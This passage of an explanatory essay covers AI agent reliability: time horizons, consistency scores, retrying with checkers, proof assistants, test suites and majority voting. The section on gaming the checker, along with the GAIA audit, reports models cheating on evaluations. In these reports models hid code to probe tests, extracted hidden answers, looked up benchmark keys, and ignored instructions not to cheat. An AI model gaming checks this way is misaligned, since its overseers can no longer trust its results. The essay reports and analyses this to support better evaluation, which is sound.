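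The rival curves fit the existing data about equally well, so more careful curve-fitting won't settle which is right. In March 2026, METR compared several curves by hiding groups of tasks and predicting the results, and the Weibull and log-logistic curves did similarly well. Ord reports that when both are fitted to the full data, the Weibull gives a 99 percent horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers horizons at 99 percent "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

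A 99.99 percent horizon may not even exist. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, so METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5 percent. It chose that limit partly because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. The curve predicted the hidden results about as well as most of the others. If this curve is correct, no task is short enough for the model to complete 99.99 percent of the time without help.

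### Running the same task again

METR's curves average over many tasks, so they don't show whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run.

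If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on each of those tasks, its pass@3 would be 62.5 percent and its pass^3 would be 37.5 percent. An agent with an even chance on every task would score 87.5 and 12.5 percent. GPT-5 would therefore gain much less from retries than that agent, but be far more dependable on the tasks it can do.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this kind of behaviour directly by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that an assistant can answer only by searching the web, reading files and combining what it finds. The second benchmark was the set of airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues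 used only the other 26. According to Princeton's page on the tasks, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel.

They planned five runs of each task and, for models that allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice. The remaining variation came from causes such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. In further runs, they made a fifth of the agent's tool calls go wrong, changed the format of the data, or had another model reword the instructions with typos and abbreviations. After each agent finished, they also asked it how confident it was that its answer was correct.

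From these runs they calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1. Four measure consistency: whether the agent gets the same outcome each time, takes similar actions, takes them in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money. Three measure how much of its success rate the agent keeps under faults, new data formats and reworded instructions. The other scores concern its confidence and its safety:

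- Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its success rate. An agent that claims 90 percent confidence and is right 55 percent of the time is badly calibrated.
- Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A coin flip would score 0.5.
- The Brier score combines these two aspects of confidence in a single number.
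- Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke none of the rules, such as checking the customer's identity and refunding the right amount.
- Harm severity measures how serious the violations were when they did occur.

### What improved

The table compares an early model, Claude 3 Haiku, with two recent ones, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The scores come from the airline pages and GAIA leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

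| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline tasks** | | | |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Success rate | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
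| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Calibration improved a great deal on both benchmarks, and so did compliance on the airline tasks. But compliance is still far from several nines. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about one in 16 conversations. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA. Without it, an agent can't tell which tasks it is likely to fail, so it can't hand those tasks to a person. An agent that is 70 percent confident about everything and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. When Rabanser and colleagues simulated agents that declined the airline tasks they were least confident about, most models did no better than they would have by declining tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5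 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to choose which tasks to decline.

Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search. Agents also tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the success rate on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues concluded from results like this that two years of rapid gains in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability. On the tracker's overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.69 and the top model scores 0.87.

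Some of Claude 3 Haiku's 0.69 comes from tasks that it always fails, because these count as consistent. This works against the effect of the low starting point, which would make the improvement look more impressive. The model also scores 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks, where its success rate is already so low that worse conditions can't reduce it much. As a model improves, many tasks move from certain failure to occasional success, so its consistency score can fall even though it has become more useful.

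Rabanser and colleagues designed the scores this way to separate reliability from capability. They concede that the distinction would disappear for an agent that always succeeded, but note that current agents are far from that. Still, a consistency score only helps someone decide whether to use an agent if they also know its success rate.

### How often all three runs succeed

Pass^3 combines the two, and we can work it out for the airline tasks from the published scores. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5 percent corresponds to 62 successes in 78 attempts, so the tracker's figures seem to come from three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task's outcome consistency is 1 if all the runs end the same way and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's average of 0.829 means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results. To reach 62 successes, it must have completed 18 or 19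 of the other 21 tasks every time.

The same calculation works for the other models, including the two on the tracker's page for Google's models.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all three runs | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1 to 3 of 26 | 8 to 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 12 or 13 of 26 | 18 or 19 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 18 or 19 of 26 | 23 or 24 of 26 |
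| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 19 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 18 or 19 of 26 | 24 or 25 of 26 |

GPT-5.5's pass^3 is therefore between 69 and 73 percent. If it had a 79.5 percent chance of success on each task, its pass^3 would be only 50 percent. The actual figure is higher because it tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. For the same reason, its pass@3 is between 88 and 92 percent, short of the 99 percent that independent attempts would give.

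The number of requests that the agent handled correctly in all three tries (pass^3) rose by about half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while its outcome consistency rose by only 0.03. The newest agents still got more than a quarter of the requests wrong at least once in three tries. The small gaps between the last three models mean little, since a single task accounts for almost four percentage points.

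### How far the scores carry

A benchmark score may differ from the success rate an airline would see in practice. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a reactor's shutdown system because they have defined what counts as a failure, how often the system will have to act and under what conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of this is settled for AI agents, which may encounter any website or request and can reach the right result in an unsafe way. They therefore present their scores as a first way of comparing agents, not as failure rates in the engineering sense.

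The study also covers just two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each. The researchers used a language model to judge safety violations, and it can make mistakes. They also turned off the randomness in word choice, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

Even the success rates had to be corrected. While auditing their GAIA scaffold, the Princeton researchers found that agents could read the correct answers in a file stored alongside the task, and that some had looked them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They closed these loopholes before publishing the final results. They also fixed faults that had lowered the agents' scores, such as a missing component that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail.

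Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks shouldn't work unattended, and the scores support this. None of the 15 models averaged more than about 80 percent across the two benchmarks, and even the better ones were poor at predicting which tasks they would fail, so an unattended agent would pass many of its errors on to customers. The researchers didn't test any agent with a human reviewer, so the scores don't measure how many failures a reviewer would have caught, or how useful the agents would be as assistants.

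## Repeated attempts with a checker

An agent that fails a fifth of its tasks may still be useful if its users can tell good results from bad ones. The simplest method is to generate a result, check it, and try again if it fails. For example, a programmer might rerun a coding agent until the tests pass.

Suppose first that the checker, which could be a test suite, another model or a person, never makes a mistake. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a correct result within k attempts is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate per attempt. An agent with a 90 percent success rate fails four times in a row on one task in 10,000, so four attempts are enough to reach a 99.99 percent success rate.

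| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for 99% | Attempts needed for 99.99% | Average attempts used if there is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 3 | 6 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| 10% | 44 | 88 | 10 |
| 1% | 459 | 917 | 100 |

An agent that usually succeeds rarely uses all its attempts, so retrying adds little work. If the checker does reject every attempt, the failure is fairly benign, because nobody receives a wrong result and the system can pass the task to a person.

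Retrying doesn't undo harm from a failed attempt, such as a payment to the wrong account. Even when failed attempts are harmless, the formula overestimates reliability if the checker makes mistakes or the same tasks keep failing.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker can reject a correct result or pass a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. Its true acceptance rate is the share of correct results that it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts. Together they determine how far we can trust a result that has passed:

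odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate).

The odds are the chance that a result is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of correct results and 5 percent of wrong ones. A correct result is then 19 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a result that passes has odds of 76 to 1, or a 98.7 percent chance of being correct. Passing a second, independent check multiplies the odds by 19 again. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts.

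| Checks that a result must pass | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 80% |
| One | 7,600 | 100 | 400 | 98.7% |
| Two | 7,220 | 5 | 780 | 99.93% |
| Three | 6,859 | 0.25 | 1,141 | 99.996% |

Three fairly ordinary checks are enough to turn a component that is right 80 percent of the time into a system whose accepted results are right more than 99.99 percent of the time. But the checks also reject one correct result in seven. The system needs about 1.5 attempts for each result it accepts, which is a minor burden if an attempt takes a minute of computing but a serious one if it requires a laboratory experiment.

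The checks are independent if a wrong result that gets past the first is no more likely than other wrong results to get past the second. Checkers that tend to miss the same errors don't meet this condition, so a third check may add far less than another factor of 19.

Retrying can't raise accuracy above the level the checks set. With one check, 98.7 percent of accepted results are correct however many attempts the agent makes, because a result that passes on the fifth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. More attempts only reduce the number of tasks left without an answer.

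*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes a program built on the odds rule. The program generates a result and submits it to several checkers. If they all accept, it returns the result. Otherwise it tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts it reports that it has no answer. In a simulation, two checks raised the success rate from 55 to 98 percent and four raised it to 99.9 percent, as the rule predicts for checkers with a ratio of six. The simulated checkers behave as the formula assumes, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real checkers. Aksu also recommends treating a checker's crash or timeout as a rejection, so that wrong results don't get through when a checker breaks down.

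### Easy and hard tasks

The calculation so far assumes that every task has the same chance of success. Suppose an agent with an average success rate of 50 percent keeps trying until the checker described above accepts a result. If its chance of success is 50 percent on every task, 95 percent of the accepted results are correct.

Now suppose the agent has a 99 percent chance of success on half of the tasks and a 1 percent chance on the other half. Its average is still 50 percent. On the easy tasks, almost all accepted results are correct. On the hard tasks, the agent's results are mostly wrong, and it takes 17 attempts on average before the checker accepts a result. Only 16 percent of those accepted results are correct. Across all the tasks, 58 percent of accepted results are correct.

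The agent does so badly because a rejection is strong evidence that the task is hard. The chance of success on a randomly chosen task falls from 50 percent before the first attempt to 7 percent after one rejection. Limiting the number of attempts therefore makes a great difference.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct results accepted, per 1,000 tasks | Wrong results accepted, per 1,000 tasks | Share of accepted results that are correct |
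|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 3 | 513 | 70 | 88% |
| 10 | 536 | 191 | 74% |
| No limit | 580 | 420 | 58% |

Compared with a single attempt, removing the limit on attempts adds 105 correct results and 395 wrong ones. Even if the extra attempts cost nothing, this is worthwhile only if a wrong result does less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. An agent whose checker makes mistakes should usually give up early and hand the task over.

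METR's data look more like the mixed case, according to Beth Barnes. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, she distinguishes how reliably an agent completes one task over repeated attempts from the share of tasks it can do. She says that on almost all of METR's tasks, a model either succeeds every time or fails every time. That description doesn't fully fit GPT-5, which succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, or GPT-5.5, which did the same on about a fifth of Princeton's airline tasks.

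The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. METR's tasks vary so much in length that many are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. Retrying helps more near the limit of a model's ability, where mixed results are more common. David Rein says METR generally needs to spend hundreds or even low thousands of dollars on computing to be confident that a new model can't do a task, because the model may just need more attempts.

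### Experiments with many attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts alone could improve a model's results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56 percent at least once, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system at the time.

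If the model had a 15.9 percent chance of solving every issue, five attempts at each would have solved 58 percent of them. It needed 250 attempts to solve slightly fewer, so its chances must have varied widely between issues. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. When it does, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor.

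They argued that these gains directly improve performance in coding and formal proofs, because a computer can verify the answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) disputes this for coding because incorrect programs can pass unit tests, which run small pieces of a program and compare the output with the expected answer. Any advantage of 250 attempts over ten therefore depends on how many of the extra passes are false.

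Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but more recent work on checking also finds the largest gains on tasks with mixed results. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) tested three small models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. As the model writes out its reasoning, an algebra program tests each equation by substituting numbers. If the two sides differ, the program interrupts the model, shows it the discrepancy and lets it continue from the faulty line, so the model gets some feedback as well as another try.

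Accuracy rose by between 1.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The model that gained most went from 62.4 to 68 percent, and about 82 percent of its net gain came from problems it had solved in some of its other runs but not all of them. It gained little on problems it had always solved or always failed. The pattern was less clear for the other two models. The algebra program takes only about 25 milliseconds per check, but it checks only explicit equations, so a model that misreads the question and then calculates correctly will pass every check.

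### Proof assistants

Proof assistants come closest to being perfect checkers of AI work. Lean, one of them, is a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel should reject a faulty proof, however plausible it looks.

Such a strict checker is most valuable when most attempts fail. Suppose a model works on 4,000 open problems, solves 400 of them and writes convincing but wrong proofs for the rest. A checker that accepts 95 percent of correct proofs and 5 percent of wrong ones would pass 380 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so only 68 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct.

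In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics on about this scale. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version.

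Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one invalidated its central argument and two results that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

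We can't work out an error rate from the three withdrawals, because nobody has carefully checked the whole collection. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries about the more than half that haven't been verified in Lean.

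*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that successfully checking a proof establishes correctness only relative to the formal statement and the definitions it depends on. If someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean can't check the translation, because the original theorem is in English.

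A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its Lean proof was valid even though the argument it had been asked to translate was wrong.

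Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof is slightly different. They claim only that the Lean code can't confirm the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. They also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as they did.

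How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, if it states the theorem correctly, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper has to check it separately.

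### Test suites

Programmers can run a test suite in minutes, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. METR (2026) investigated how much the tests miss in SWE-bench Verified, another set of software issues, which people screened to remove unfair tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

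The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for some arbitrariness in their judgements. METR had them also review 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these, so METR divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68. Without this adjustment, a model produced an acceptable patch for only a third to a half as many issues as it passed the tests for.

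If half of the patches that pass the tests are acceptable, the odds that a passing patch is acceptable are only 1 to 1. Rerunning an agent until it passes the same tests will produce more passing patches, but about half of them will still be unacceptable. To raise the acceptable share to 99 percent, a further check would need to pass acceptable patches 99 times as often as unacceptable ones, a ratio five times that of the checker in the earlier examples.

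But many of the rejected patches would have done no harm. The maintainers turned some down for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR notes that the agents had one try and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, and newer models might do better. So the study shows that passing these tests is weak evidence that a patch is ready to use, but it doesn't measure how often patches fail dangerously.

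Tests can also reject valid patches, though METR found this in only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit of coding benchmarks explains that the original developers often wrote the tests to confirm one specific change, so a different but equally good solution can fail. Retrying does more harm than good when a test rejects nearly every correct solution to a task, because a patch that eventually passes is more likely to be wrong than one chosen at random.

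### Model judges

Much work has neither a formal proof nor a useful test suite. For an essay, a legal summary or a research plan, the available checker is often another language model. These models are flexible, but confidently worded, well-written mistakes can mislead them as well as people.

Weak judges can still help if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct results and 30 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of only three. If 80 percent of all results are correct, 92 percent of the results it accepts will be correct. Requiring three such independent judges to accept a result raises the ratio to 27 and the share of accepted results that are correct to 99 percent, but it also rejects 27 percent of the correct results.

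Aksu recommends asking a judge to find a specific flaw or a counterexample instead of rating quality, because a wrong result can more easily win approval than survive a search for errors. Another checker can also confirm a specific objection. When Bastounis and colleagues suspected a mismatch in one part of the Navier–Stokes proof, they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies there. It found the extra derivative in less than four minutes and gave the lines of code where it appeared. They had told it which lemma to examine, so this doesn't show how many errors it would have found unaided.

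Aksu also advises against assuming that a judge is accurate. The judge's acceptance rates have to come from cases where someone later learns the right answer, for example through human spot checks. A judge that is good at catching ordinary mistakes may do much worse on the work of a model that is trying to get its approval.

### Gaming the checker

The odds rule treats the false acceptance rate as fixed, but an agent can raise it by looking for incorrect results that pass the check. If the rate in the first example rises from 5 to 50 percent, the share of accepted results that are correct falls from 98.7 to 88 percent, although the agent is as capable as before.

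METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

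The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

An automatic scorer that failed to detect any of the cheating would have given the last figure, which is more than 20 times the first. But counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term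 trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Even proof assistants can have bugs. In older versions of Lean, a command called "apply?" could report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows how retrying makes such a gap more damaging. In one experiment, a model appeared to prove 13 of 659 theorems with 32 attempts each, and 18 with 128 attempts. An audit then removed every proof that depended on an unproved step, leaving nine proofs with 32 attempts and ten with 128. The extra attempts had added five apparent proofs but only one real one, raising the share of accepted proofs that were false from 31 to 44 percent. The numbers are small, but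 we would expect this rise when most tasks are beyond the model and it keeps trying until something passes.

Telling agents not to cheat doesn't always stop them. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to. Rein describes similar behaviour in METR's tests. He says models will agree in conversation that a shortcut isn't what the user wanted, but take it anyway when doing the task.

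Researchers therefore try to keep the checker out of the agent's reach. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a system that makes sure the agent hasn't altered the theorem or added assumptions, then checks the proof again in a clean directory. *OEIS Open* (2026) goes further and runs the final check in a separate, isolated environment, because an agent could tamper with the copy of Lean it works with. A second program then rechecked the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 had submitted for a set of 492 conjectures. It confirmed all the accepted proofs except those for five conjectures whose Lean versions had a defect. It also confirmed two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because that checker ran out of computing resources.

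Most checkers have no kernel to fall back on, so their owners have to keep watching for gaming. Aksu suggests regularly comparing accepted results with the truth, replacing some of the checks with ones the agent hasn't seen, and handing more tasks to people when false acceptances rise. If the checker comes to accept wrong results as often as correct ones, the ratio in the odds rule falls to one, and passing the check is no longer evidence that a result is correct.

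## Voting and splitting work into small steps

Many tasks have no good checker, but we can still run each one several times and take the most common answer. Voting works without anyone knowing which answer is right, as long as the answers can be compared.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, asked in his 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* whether a machine made of unreliable components could do a long calculation without errors accumulating. Computers then contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. He assumed that each component gives the wrong output with a small probability ε whenever it operates, independently of the others.

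In his simplest design, the machine performs each operation three times and sends the results to a majority component, which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each input is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority component can misfire too, so its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the inputs are wrong 10 percent of the time and the majority component misfires 1 percent of the time, the component's output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. Voting again on three such outputs lowers the error rate to 1.4 percent, but further rounds never get it below about 1.03 percent, because the last majority component still misfires 1 percent of the time.

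Repeated voting of this kind works only if ε is below one in six. Above that threshold, errors grow with each round until the output is no better than a coin flip. The threshold for a whole machine is lower, because the components that do the calculating also make errors.

To avoid depending on a single final voter, von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of lines and counting it as "on" if nearly all the lines are on. Extra components repeatedly recombine the lines at random to correct the few that are wrong. He showed that this design can make a machine as reliable as its builder wants if each component's error rate is below about 1 percent, but it needs a great many lines per signal. With an error rate of 0.5 percent per component, a bundle of 1,000 lines gives the wrong signal about 2.7 percent of the time, and a bundle of 5,000 about four times in a million.

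In AI systems, the final voter is usually a few lines of ordinary code that count matching answers and rarely fail. If another language model decides which answers match or which one wins, its error rate limits the reliability of the whole system, just as the error rate of the last majority component does.

### Majority votes

Suppose the votes are counted perfectly, the voters' errors are independent, and each of three voters is right 90 percent of the time. All three are right 72.9 percent of the time and exactly two are right 24.3 percent of the time, so the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. The table assumes the worst case, in which all wrong voters give the same wrong answer.

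| Voters | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 80% | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 13 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 77.1% | 22.9% |
| 31 | over 99.9999% | 99.99% | 87.2% | 12.8% |

A majority vote needs 13 voters, each correct 90 percent of the time, to reach 99.99 percent reliability. An equally accurate agent with a perfect checker needs at most four attempts, because only one attempt has to be correct, whereas in a vote the correct attempts have to outnumber the wrong ones.

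The last column shows what happens when voters are wrong more often than right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when larger groups choose better while studying juries in 1785. Adding voters raises the group's success rate toward 100 percent if each voter is right more than half the time, but lowers it toward zero if each is right less than half the time.

Condorcet considered only two options. When there are many possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any other. If an agent is right 40 percent of the time and its errors are scattered over dozens of different answers, the right answer can still win a large vote.

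The condition applies to each task separately, so a good average doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Suppose an agent is right 95 percent of the time on four-fifths of its tasks and 20 percent of the time on the rest, and its errors on any given task are always the same wrong answer. Its average is 80 percent. A vote among 13 attempts gets nearly all the easy tasks right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so the average rises only to 80.1 percent. If every task had an 80 percent chance of success, the same vote would raise the average to 99.3 percent.

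More voters can't help with those hard tasks, so the failure rate stays close to 20 percent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when teams of agents outperform single ones. In this model, too, the failure rate of a vote approaches a fixed limit as the number of voters grows. When computing power is plentiful, the better choice between voting and letting one agent work longer is then the method with the lower limit.

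### Voting on every step

A vote on the final result of a long task is often useless, because a component that makes small errors throughout may never produce a correct result to vote for. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, proposed voting on every step instead. Their system, MAKER, came from the AI lab of the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. It handles each step as follows:

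1. The program gives a language model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current state of the task, and asks for one move and the state that results.
2. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new state match exactly.
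4. It records the winning move and passes the new state to the next agent, which doesn't see any earlier reasoning.

To calculate the reliability of a step, they assume that the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Any run of votes in which the right answer wins has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, we get a run in which the wrong answer wins. The first run is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, so those are the odds that the vote is correct. The success rate per step is therefore

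1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

At p = 0.9, the odds on a single answer are 9 to 1, and each additional vote of lead multiplies them by nine.

| Required lead, k | Success rate per step | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | practically none | 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | practically none | 3.7 |
| 5 | 99.998% | practically none | 6.2 |
| 6 | 99.9998% | 15% | 7.5 |
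| 7 | 99.99998% | 81% | 8.7 |
| 8 | 99.999998% | 98% | 10 |

Stopping the vote as soon as one answer has a large enough lead saves many votes. Reaching a lead of five takes about six votes on average and gives a higher success rate than always taking 13 votes. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At p = 0.9, a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only about three votes larger.

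These savings depend on keeping the steps small. If one agent had to produce 100 steps at once, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, it would almost never get them all right, and two agents would rarely give identical answers. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost about 34,000 times as much as with one step per agent.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. They report that leading models working alone had managed five or six disks fairly reliably, but failed beyond that.

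They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They tested several models on a random sample of steps and chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't do extended reasoning, because they projected it would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. An open model looked even cheaper, but they found its provider less dependable, which mattered for a run of more than three million calls.

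The model made about one error in 1,000 steps when its replies were short. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 mistakes on average in the full puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95 percent chance of solving it. At exactly one error in 1,000 steps, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance with a lead of three, but only 35 percent with a lead of two.

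MAKER solved the puzzle without a single wrong move. Almost every step needed only a few votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The system would have succeeded even with a simpler rule that accepted the first answer to get three votes.

Some steps were much harder than the formula assumes. Step 10,241, for example, took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and so made an illegal move. Two of these replies made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently. Because MAKER requires an exact match, it counted them as different answers and did not add their votes together.

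Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, and in some of them the model kept repeating the same reasoning. MAKER's red-flagging discarded replies that were over 750 tokens or badly formatted. Discarding the long ones hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare, but discarding both kinds greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

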